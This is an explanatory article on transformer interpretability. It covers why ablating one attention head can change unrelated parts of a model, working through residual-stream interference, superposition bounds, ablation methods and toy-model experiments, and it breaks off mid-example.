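# Interference in the residual stream: why removing one attention head can change unrelated parts of a transformer

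## The residual stream, attention heads and ablation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one place in a text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information at a single place. These parts are connected only through a shared vector called the residual stream. Each part takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it.

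Researchers often study what a part of a model does by switching it off and seeing what changes, a procedure called ablation. In transformers the results can be confusing, because ablating one attention head sometimes changes behaviour or internal activity that has no obvious link to that head. One explanation is interference, where the outputs of different parts overlap in the shared vector, so a part picks up signals irrelevant to its function. There are several competing explanations.

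### The stream as a running sum

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in many experiments on this subject, first turns each token and its position into a vector of 768 numbers. The vector then passes through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP with 3,072 neurons. Every head and every MLP adds another vector of 768 numbers to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

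Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector as a communication channel between layers. If $e$ is the initial embedding and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the outputs so far, the stream at any point is just

$$x = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n .$$

The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever a layer adds stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The meaningful units are directions and sets of directions, called subspaces, rather than the 768 individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get exactly the same model.

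*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds an output to the stream. This can be an attention layer, one head, an MLP or a single neuron, depending on how finely one divides the sum.

### How a head reads and writes

An attention head reads from the stream at some positions and writes to the stream at another. At each position $j$ it multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_V$, which compresses the vector to a much shorter one, often of 64 or 128 numbers (64 in GPT-2 small). It takes a weighted average of these short vectors over the current position and the earlier ones. A second matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to full width, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

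$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because its input is first reduced to a vector of 64 numbers. Through this route, the head can read from at most 64 of the stream's dimensions and write to at most 64, which need not be the same ones.

To get the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, the head computes a query from the stream at position $i$ and a key from the stream at each position $j$. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, then applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The queries, keys and values are therefore three separate inputs from the stream. A change upstream can alter what the head copies, through the values, or where it copies from, through the queries and keys.

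Two components in different layers have no weights between them, but one can calculate how strongly the stream links them. Elhage and colleagues do this by multiplying the matrix with which the earlier component writes by the matrix with which the later one reads:

$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_I^{(2)}\, W_O^{(1)} .$$

They call the entries of this product virtual weights. Suppose that in a two-dimensional stream, one neuron writes along the direction $(1, 0)$ and a later neuron reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The virtual weight is their dot product, 0.6, so if the first neuron adds 5 units to the stream, the second one's input changes by 3. If the later neuron read along $(0, 1)$ instead, the virtual weight would be zero and its input would not change. The two neurons are cooperating if the later one uses the 3 units to help the model predict text, but the 3 units are interference if they serve no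 function and merely disturb its input. The virtual weight is the same in both cases, which is a large part of why interference is hard to identify from weights alone.

Attention heads could in principle avoid interference. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's subspaces have few dimensions compared with the residual stream, so two heads can easily write to completely separate subspaces and never interact.

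This account leaves out normalisation, the rescaling that the model applies to the stream before a component reads it. In LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, a common alternative, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the whole stream at that position. Virtual weights therefore describe a link only up to a rescaling that varies with the input, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes. The model divides the stream in the same way once more, just before the unembedding.

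### The running example

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from one small task, called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the examples.

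Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, pass this on to the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name movers sit in the last few layers, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", and copy the name into the stream at that position. The copying is quite general. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the value and output matrices of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two further heads, the negative name movers, lower the logits of the names they attend to. Backup heads start moving names when the usual ones are removed.

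GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task because success is easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly for that reason and reports an accuracy of about 80% in its own run.

### What to put in the head's place

To ablate a head, an experimenter runs the model and overwrites the head's output before the later layers run. There are three common replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses the output that the same head produced on a different text.

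It helps to split the head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the present input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both the mean $\mu$ and the deviation $\delta(x)$ from a head's output. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation also keeps $\mu$, but replaces $\delta(x)$ with the deviation from another text.

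Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation to zero ablation. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may have come to rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They computed their averages over sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names. Ablating a name-mover head this way preserves the signal that a name is due but removes the information about which name. The choice of texts matters because averaging over the original sentences, they say, would have left in some of the information that helps with the task.

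In all three methods, the replacement carries no information about the particular input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, treat this as the requirement for properly removing a component. The methods can still produce very different results because a replacement can also add something misleading.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Overwriting a head's output changes the prediction in two ways. The head's own contribution drops out of the final sum, and later components produce different outputs because they receive a different stream as input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) separate these two effects using definitions from causal inference.

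An invented example with three components illustrates the definitions. All three write to the residual stream at the end of the Mary sentence, and the normalisation divisor stays fixed.

- A is a name-mover head that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary".
- B is a later head that adds 1.0, but adds 2.0 if A's output is missing.
- C is a later MLP that cancels a quarter of whatever A wrote, and so adds −0.5.

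The logit of "Mary" is 2.5. Now zero-ablate A.

| Contribution to "Mary" | Intact model | A removed from the final sum only | A removed from what B and C read only | A removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Change | | −2.0 (direct) | +1.5 (indirect) | −0.5 (total) |

The direct effect of A is the 2.0 it contributes through the stream alone, with B and C held fixed. The indirect effect comes from how B and C respond when A is removed. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which here is only a quarter of the size of the direct effect, so someone who looked at the total effect alone would conclude that A hardly matters.

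Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe how to measure each effect in a real model. For the total effect, they replace the head's output and let the rest of the model run. For the direct effect, they run the model unchanged, then subtract the head's output from the final stream and add the substitute. For the indirect effect, they replace the head's output before the later layers run, then restore the original in the final stream. The direct and indirect changes add up exactly to the total in the table, but only approximately in a real model, because the divisor also changes.

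Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the total change minus the direct change. For A this is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Self-repair can also be negative. Suppose that B depended on A's output, and that its contribution fell from 1.0 to 0.2 when A was ablated. The logit would then drop from 2.5 to 0.2, a loss of 2.3, which is more than A's direct contribution of 2.0. They call this downstream breakage.

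An ablation can also block only some of a head's indirect effects. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a procedure that records every attention pattern in one run, then removes a head in a second run while forcing all the patterns to stay as recorded. Later heads still attend where they did before, so removing the head can affect them only through the values they copy.

The direct effect has a practical attraction, which is that one can read it off without ablating anything. The final stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix, so the logit of a token $t$ is itself a sum with one term per component:

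$$\text{direct effect of } c_k \text{ on } t = \frac{1}{S}\, W_U[t] \cdot c_k ,$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$ and $S$ is the final divisor in the intact run, with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded into $W_U$. This method is direct logit attribution. For the logit difference, one uses the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John". Only components that write at the last position get a score. A head that writes at an earlier position can influence the answer only through some later head that carries its output forward, so its direct effect is zero however much the model depends on it.

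The terms can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention-head channels in eighteen models, and found that those against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net result. A large direct effect may therefore be offset by an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

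Direct logit attribution also assumes that what a component writes is still in the stream at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that later components may erase it. In the table, C erases part of what A writes. The method attributes 2.0 to A and −0.5 to C as if the two contributions were independent, although C writes its −0.5 only because A wrote first.

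### What "unrelated" can mean

The puzzle is why removing one head can change behaviours or components unrelated to it. An unrelated behaviour would change if, for example, removing a name-mover head made GPT-2 small worse at closing brackets, a task the head does not appear to serve. An unrelated component would be affected if the input to a later neuron shifted even though the neuron makes no use of what the head writes.

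Neither kind of change implies the other. A neuron's input can shift slightly without visibly changing the predictions, and a behaviour can suffer because the head had an unnoticed role in it. Both meanings of "unrelated" also depend on a negative claim, that a head does not serve a behaviour or that a neuron does not use an output, which is much harder to establish than a positive one.

There are five main candidate causes, and a single ablation can involve all of them.

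- Overlapping subspaces: a model has far more components than its stream has dimensions, so a head's output may lie partly along directions that other components read for their own purposes (superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, has the same consequence).
- Normalisation: removing a head changes the size of the stream, and with it the divisor that scales every other contribution at that position.
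- Erasure and backups: components that normally cancel the head's output stop doing so, and components that can do its job step in.
- A head with several jobs: the damaged behaviour may have belonged to the head all along, as with a head in the model Pythia-1.4B that, Gould and colleagues found, both continues sequences such as Monday, Tuesday and completes acronyms.
- An unnatural replacement value: the substitute may itself mislead later components, either by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination of signals that never came up in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

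## Theory: why a stream of fixed width makes components overlap

The argument for interference starts from the fact that far more neurons use the residual stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron writes along its own direction. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have written to the stream, and about as many have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues, who gave this example in their 2021 framework, compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expected demand for them to be very high. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading a signal and writing its negative.

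GPT-2 small is shallower, but its stream is crowded too. Each of its 144 heads can write in 64 dimensions, and each of its 36,864 neurons in one:

$$144 \times 64 + 36{,}864 = 46{,}080, \qquad \frac{46{,}080}{768} = 60 .$$

Together, the components have 60 output dimensions for every dimension of the stream. The twelve heads of a single layer could divide the stream without overlapping, since 12 × 64 is exactly 768, but that would leave no dimensions for the MLP in the same layer or for the other eleven layers.

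A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the outputs cannot all be perpendicular to each other. The figure of 60 outputs per dimension is an upper limit on how many distinct directions must share the space at once. Several neurons may write along the same direction because they contribute to the same signal, and many may be inactive on a given token.

### Superposition

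Researchers usually describe the signals in the stream as features, meaning properties of the text that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Most features are absent from any given token, so a model can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Before transformers existed, mathematicians had long studied a related problem, compressed sensing, which involves recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a much shorter list of measurements.

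Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

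A smaller case shows why this helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two on-off features that share a single number. The first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. One reader applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the number, and the other applies it to the number with its sign flipped. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case the number is 0 and both seem to be absent. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and always guessing that the other is absent would give an error of $p$. With $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 when the features share the number and 0.05 when only one is stored.

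In a wide stream there is much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. The total overlap nevertheless has a floor. For $n$ directions $w_i$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the bound

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d} .$$

The bound follows from the matrix of dot products between all pairs of directions. Its diagonal consists of $n$ ones, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least $n^2/d$, the value they reach when all $d$ are equal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared dot products, so subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

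For 46,080 directions in 768 dimensions, the typical dot product (the root mean square) is at least 0.0358, compared with 0.0361 for random directions. Training can therefore barely reduce the average overlap below chance, but it can change which pairs overlap, for instance by giving similar directions to two features that almost never occur together.

### How large the interference is

Suppose one component reads along a direction $r$ and another writes along an unrelated, random direction $w$, both of length 1. If we rotate the axes so that $r$ lies along the first one, the dot product of $r$ and $w$ is the first coordinate of $w$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The dot product is positive as often as negative, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

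Now suppose that $k$ unrelated features are active, each with strength 1. Their contributions to the reading have random signs and partly cancel. The variances add up to $k/d$, so the typical size of the interference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} .$$

With 50 active features and 768 dimensions, this comes to 0.26, against a reading of 1 when the reader's own feature is active. If an experimenter ablates a head that wrote five of the 50, the reading shifts up or down by about $\sqrt{5/768}$, or 0.08, even though the reader does not depend on that head. The largest shift among the 3,072 neurons of one MLP would typically be about 0.3.

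Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this kind of estimate into a guarantee. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, all $n$ readings fall within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2n}{\delta} .$$

For GPT-2 small's 46,080 directions, with an error of at most 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the guarantee covers only five active features. The bound is somewhat conservative, but 50 would be too many for simple readers with random directions. Interference would then have a typical size of 0.26 and exceed 0.5 about one time in 40, so more than 1,000 of the 46,080 readings would falsely indicate an active feature. A model with 50 active features would have to arrange its directions better than at random, store far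 fewer features than the count allows, or make many errors. The number 50 is an assumption, and the example is not an estimate for GPT-2 small.

Vompa points out that dividing the stream by its size does not reduce the interference relative to the signal, because it shrinks both by the same factor.

This result depends heavily on the signs being random. If all 50 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to 1.8 instead of 0.26, and the five from the ablated head would account for 0.18 of that. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that for a linear reader to stay within a fixed error on every combination of $k$ active features, the width has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$. For a typical combination, Vompa's bound grows only in proportion to $k$. In both cases, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored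 features, so adding rarely active features takes little extra width.

### How a small shift becomes a large one

A shift of 0.08 is often harmless next to a signal of 1. For example, a simplified neuron might subtract 0.5 from its reading and pass the result through a ReLU. If an ablation moves the reading from 0.10 to 0.18, the neuron still outputs 0 and nothing downstream changes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer of such neurons, with suitable directions and negative biases, can identify exactly which on-off features are active. This works with high probability for random combinations of up to roughly $d/\log n$ features, and for every combination of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$. However, the negative biases also weaken real signals.

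When the same neuron is near its threshold, the shift changes its output by a large proportion. If interference has already brought its reading to 0.55, its output is 0.05. Adding 0.08 to the reading raises the output to 0.13, more than two and a half times as much, and subtracting 0.08 reduces the output to zero. What the neuron writes to the stream changes in the same proportion.

Attention heads can amplify shifts too. To put 99% of its attention on one token out of 100, a head has to score that token about 9 points above the others, because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. A feature of strength 1 must therefore add roughly ten points to the score. At that scale, a shift of 0.08 changes the score by 0.8, which multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2. Two tokens that had split the attention evenly would then get 69% and 31%, and the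 head would copy a noticeably different mixture of information. A token that already had 99% of the attention would keep about 98% even if the shift lowered its score.

The damage from an ablation therefore depends on how many neurons and heads were close to a point where a small change in input would sharply change their output. That number varies with the text, and the width of the stream does not determine it.

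### A bias with nothing left to cancel

The estimates above treat interference as random noise that varies between texts. But part of it may be constant, because a head's average output need not be zero. Training can adapt the rest of the model to that constant part. The following derivation illustrates what could happen as a result, but it is not a finding about any particular model.

Split the head's output into average and deviation again, $\mu + \delta(x)$. A later neuron reads along $r$ and has no use for this head. On average the head still adds $r \cdot \mu$ to the neuron's input. If the neuron would work best with a bias of $b$, training can remove the nuisance by setting the bias to $b - r \cdot \mu$ instead. The head and the bias together then contribute

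$$r \cdot (\mu + \delta(x)) + b - r \cdot \mu \;=\; b + r \cdot \delta(x) ,$$

so only the varying part is left as interference. The three kinds of ablation change this sum in different ways.

| Ablation | Contribution of head and bias afterwards | Shift in the neuron's input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $b - r\cdot\mu$ | $-r\cdot\mu - r\cdot\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $b$ | $-r\cdot\delta(x)$ |
| Resample (from text $x'$) | $b + r\cdot\delta(x')$ | $r\cdot\delta(x') - r\cdot\delta(x)$ |

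Mean ablation reduces the interference at the neuron. Resample ablation replaces one random disturbance with another, so if the two texts are unrelated, the resulting shift has twice the variance of either disturbance. Zero ablation removes the constant part of the head's output but leaves the correction for it, which causes an error with the same sign on every input.

Suppose $b$ is −0.5 and $r \cdot \mu$ is 0.3, so the trained bias is −0.8. When the neuron's own feature is present, its input is 1 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. Zero ablation reduces this to 0.2, so the neuron loses 60% of its response to a feature unrelated to the head. If $r \cdot \mu$ were −0.3, the trained bias would be −0.2, and after zero ablation any interference above 0.2 would activate the neuron. With typical interference of 0.26, this would happen on about 22% of inputs without the feature, up from 2.5% before ablation.

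Wang and colleagues objected to zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output. No component relies on that average in this example, but zero ablation still disrupts the neuron because the neuron has adapted to the average being there. A steady output from some other component could also cancel the head's average, without a literal bias. Elhage and colleagues note in the 2021 framework that a stream dimension that always equals one can act as a bias.

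Some evidence supports the premise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that trained toy models tend to learn small negative biases, which offset the interference between features. They did not ablate anything in those models, so their results do not show how large an error zero ablation would cause.

### Limits on computing with overlapping features

Components also have to compute new features from the ones stored in the stream, and this takes much more width than storage does.

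*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes an MLP that checks, for every pair of on-off features, whether both are present. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives the answer for that pair. Other features also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the error stays around $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the network's width, ignoring logarithmic factors. These errors would build up over many layers, so the design alternates layers that compute with layers that reduce the error. This lets the network imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

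Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, counted parameters to prove an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. Their argument considers a network design that can produce any list of $m$ such pair checks, in any order, depending only on its weights. A list of $m$ different checks has $m!$ possible orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 m!$ bits, roughly $m \log m$. A layer of width $d$ has about $d^2$ weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network can therefore compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ features, although a stream of the same width could store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit.

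There is some disagreement about why one design reaches $d^{1.5}$ and the other nearly $d^2$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to a threshold after each stage, which restores clean values before errors can spread. Shi and colleagues argue that exact values alone cannot explain the gap, because the two results concern different tasks and count different resources. They also point out that the upper limit applies to a network that must be able to perform any task in the family, and that one specialised function may need much less.

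*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how interference spreads when a network computes over several layers. It packs many small networks, or circuits, into one large network, with only a few circuits active at a time. Signals from the active circuits spill into inactive ones, which pass them back to the active circuits as noise one layer later, so the largest errors first appear in the second layer. If a real transformer works in a similar way, removing a head could disturb a component that does not read from the head's directions, because a third component that does read from them could pass the disturbance on. However, the construction has no residual stream, and it assumes that inactive circuits can absorb small disturbances.

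These results all concern MLPs. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) derives similar limits for matching queries with keys, and argues that spreading a signal over many heads reduces interference. Ablating one of these heads would then remove part of that signal.

All of the constructions show what hand-chosen weights could do, and training may find different ones. One toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs through the model's noisy residual stream, and the advantage vanished without it.

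### How much room a model has

Overlap probably affects a trained model less than these calculations suggest. In GPT-2 small, a head can avoid the outputs of eleven earlier heads by reading only from directions perpendicular to everything they write, and it still has 64 dimensions left to read from. A head in the last layer has 132 heads and eleven MLPs before it, so it cannot avoid all their outputs unless many of them write to the same subspaces. But it only needs to avoid the strongest and most frequent signals. By comparison, a head that read from 64 random dimensions would pick up a twelfth of the squared length of another head's output, or about 29% of its length.

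Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that in models with a wide residual stream, the token embedding and the unembedding use only a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free for communication between layers.

Two outputs can overlap without causing interference. Suppose one neuron writes along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. A reader along $(1, 0)$ picks up both, but a reader along $(1, -0.75)$ gets 1 from the first neuron and 0 from the second. Garg and colleagues stress that a reader's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the unrelated outputs, while the outputs themselves can be far from perpendicular to each other. Choosing readers this way can eliminate interference completely only when there are no more outputs than dimensions. With more outputs, keeping interference low also depends on sparsity.

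Some overlap is useful. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together, so similar directions make each easier to detect. If an ablation removed one and weakened the other, the effect would not be interference in the strict sense, because the model was using the link. Overlap can also occur without a shortage of space. Shi and colleagues describe models in which several features share a neuron because of how training started, even though each could have had its own.

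Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when features share dimensions, the connections between them must also share weights, so some virtual weights are useful and others are by-products of the sharing. They trained a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and found that the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not reliably separate them. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes the same difficulty in a trained one-layer transformer.

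Components must overlap once a model uses more directions than its stream has dimensions. The effect of removing a head depends on how many features are active, which of them overlap after training, and how close the components that read from the stream are to their thresholds. One has to measure all three in trained models.

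## Experiments on models trained for the purpose

Interference is easier to measure in a model trained for research than in GPT-2 small. The researcher can leave out complicating parts, train on data with a known structure, or change the design of the residual stream.

### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy model to imitate a larger and sparser network, so they knew which of its connections were useful. A connection's effect on the loss, the error that training minimises, was a good guide to its usefulness, but its size was not. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also used the effect on the loss to judge connections, this time in a transformer trained on ordinary text and computer code, where nobody knows the useful connections in advance.

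Their transformer has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. The residual stream has width 256, the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and the model has 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation, so virtual weights describe the links exactly. They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output using a larger number of features (here 4,096), only a few of which are active at a time.

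Next they calculated the weight of every link that the stream makes possible. For example, the weight of the direct link from the input token "IN" to the logit of "E" is the dot product of the embedding of "IN" with the unembedding row for "E". The 5,120 possible inputs consist of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. The result is about 331 million virtual weights in six groups.

| Link | Virtual weights (millions) |
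|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Input through a head to logit | 83.9 |
| Input through a head to feature | 83.9 |
| Pair of inputs to a head's attention score | 104.9 |

Training cannot set these weights independently. The direct links from tokens to logits form a table of 16.8 million numbers, but every link passes through the same 256 dimensions, so the table has rank at most 256. Raising one entry changes others, and some entries become large even though they serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a link through the stream that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

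They gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how far the weight moves the model's predictions. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful one. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the formulas are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\big],$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s w \cdot \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big].$$

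Here $s$ is the strength of the source (1 if the input token is present and 0 if not), $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $t$ is the actual next token. The averages run over a large sample of text. Effectiveness approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, which is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both scores are in nats, the unit of the loss. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model has a loss of 3.38 on text it had not seen.

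A large weight can matter little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the source token is present and one weight adds 4 to the logit of a token whose probability is one in a million. Its effectiveness is 0.000008. Another weight adds only 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3, but its effectiveness is 0.105, about 13,000 times as much. If that second token turns out to be correct 30% of the time, the weight's helpfulness is about 0.09. If the token is never correct, the second term in the formula is zero and the helpfulness is −0.21.

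### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which occurs in capitals in some academic paper titles in its training data. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Of the three routes to the output, the direct route from the input gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". But all three also give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

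The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the prediction, it raises the loss. It does little damage because the other routes lower the "utions" logit enough. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible continuations in capitals.

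The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as in a feature that detects Chinese text, where they lead to Chinese characters and punctuation. But for a feature that detects word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

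Most virtual weights in the model have little effect on its loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size, smallest first, raised it far more. In a sample chosen to include many highly effective weights, the most effective ones were helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

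Turner and colleagues also took a random sample of 7,765 weights and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights were helpful, about 13% had no effect and the remaining 40% or so were harmful, although many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights gives a total harm of roughly 0.5 nats per token, but this estimate is very rough because the sample is small and the effects of removing many weights may not add up. Still, it suggests that interference can do noticeable harm even when almost every instance is negligible.

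### What the one-layer model can show about removing a head

Removing one virtual weight is very different from removing a head, because ablating any head removes about 68 million virtual weights at once, a fifth of the total, including both helpful and harmful ones. Turner and colleagues did not ablate whole heads. Their model has only one layer, so it also has no later heads that an ablation could disturb.

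The model has an MLP that reads the stream after the heads have written to it, and one of the MLP's features shows how a disturbance could arise. This feature is active mainly on line breaks in repetitive code. It receives two inputs that depend on the position in the text, one directly and one through the attention heads. When one rises, the other falls by almost exactly the same amount (slope −0.993), so their sum is roughly constant.

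Zero-ablating the heads would remove the counterpart to the direct input, so a feature that detects line breaks would start to vary with position. Mean ablation would have the same problem unless the average were taken separately at each position. This is the kind of failure derived in the previous section for a constant bias. Here, a trained model contains the components that could produce it, but nobody has yet run the ablation.

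The model is less crowded than GPT-2 small in that its heads and neurons have 5 output dimensions for every dimension of the stream, compared with 60. The interference between "IN" and "utions" comes from representing thousands of tokens in 256 dimensions and would exist without any heads. Without normalisation, removing a head also could not rescale the other links.

### Separate subspaces do not imply separate heads

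If side effects came only from overlap in the stream, they should disappear when a model stores unrelated information in perpendicular subspaces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers that store it this way. The training data came from five independent random processes. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The transformers received only the tokens, with no indication that there were five processes.

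To predict the next token, a model can track the likely state of each of the five processes separately, which takes two numbers per process, or ten in total. It could instead track every combination of states, which would take 242 numbers. The transformers learned the first solution. In a residual stream of width 120, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and the subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. Shai and colleagues found much the same at width 480, where all 242 numbers would have fitted.

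*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines the attention heads of transformers trained on data of this kind. Although the processes have perpendicular subspaces, the heads need not divide up the same way. One head may serve a single process, several heads may serve one process together, or one head may contribute to several processes. The outcome depends on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

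This is possible because prediction depends only on the sum of what the heads write. In an invented example, two processes, A and B, are represented in perpendicular subspaces, and there are two earlier tokens. To predict correctly, the model has to copy information about A from the two tokens in the proportions (0.5, 0.5), and about B in the proportions (0.7, 0.3).

One solution uses a separate head for each process. Head 1 attends to the tokens with weights (0.5, 0.5) and writes only to A's subspace. Head 2 attends with weights (0.7, 0.3) and writes only to B's.

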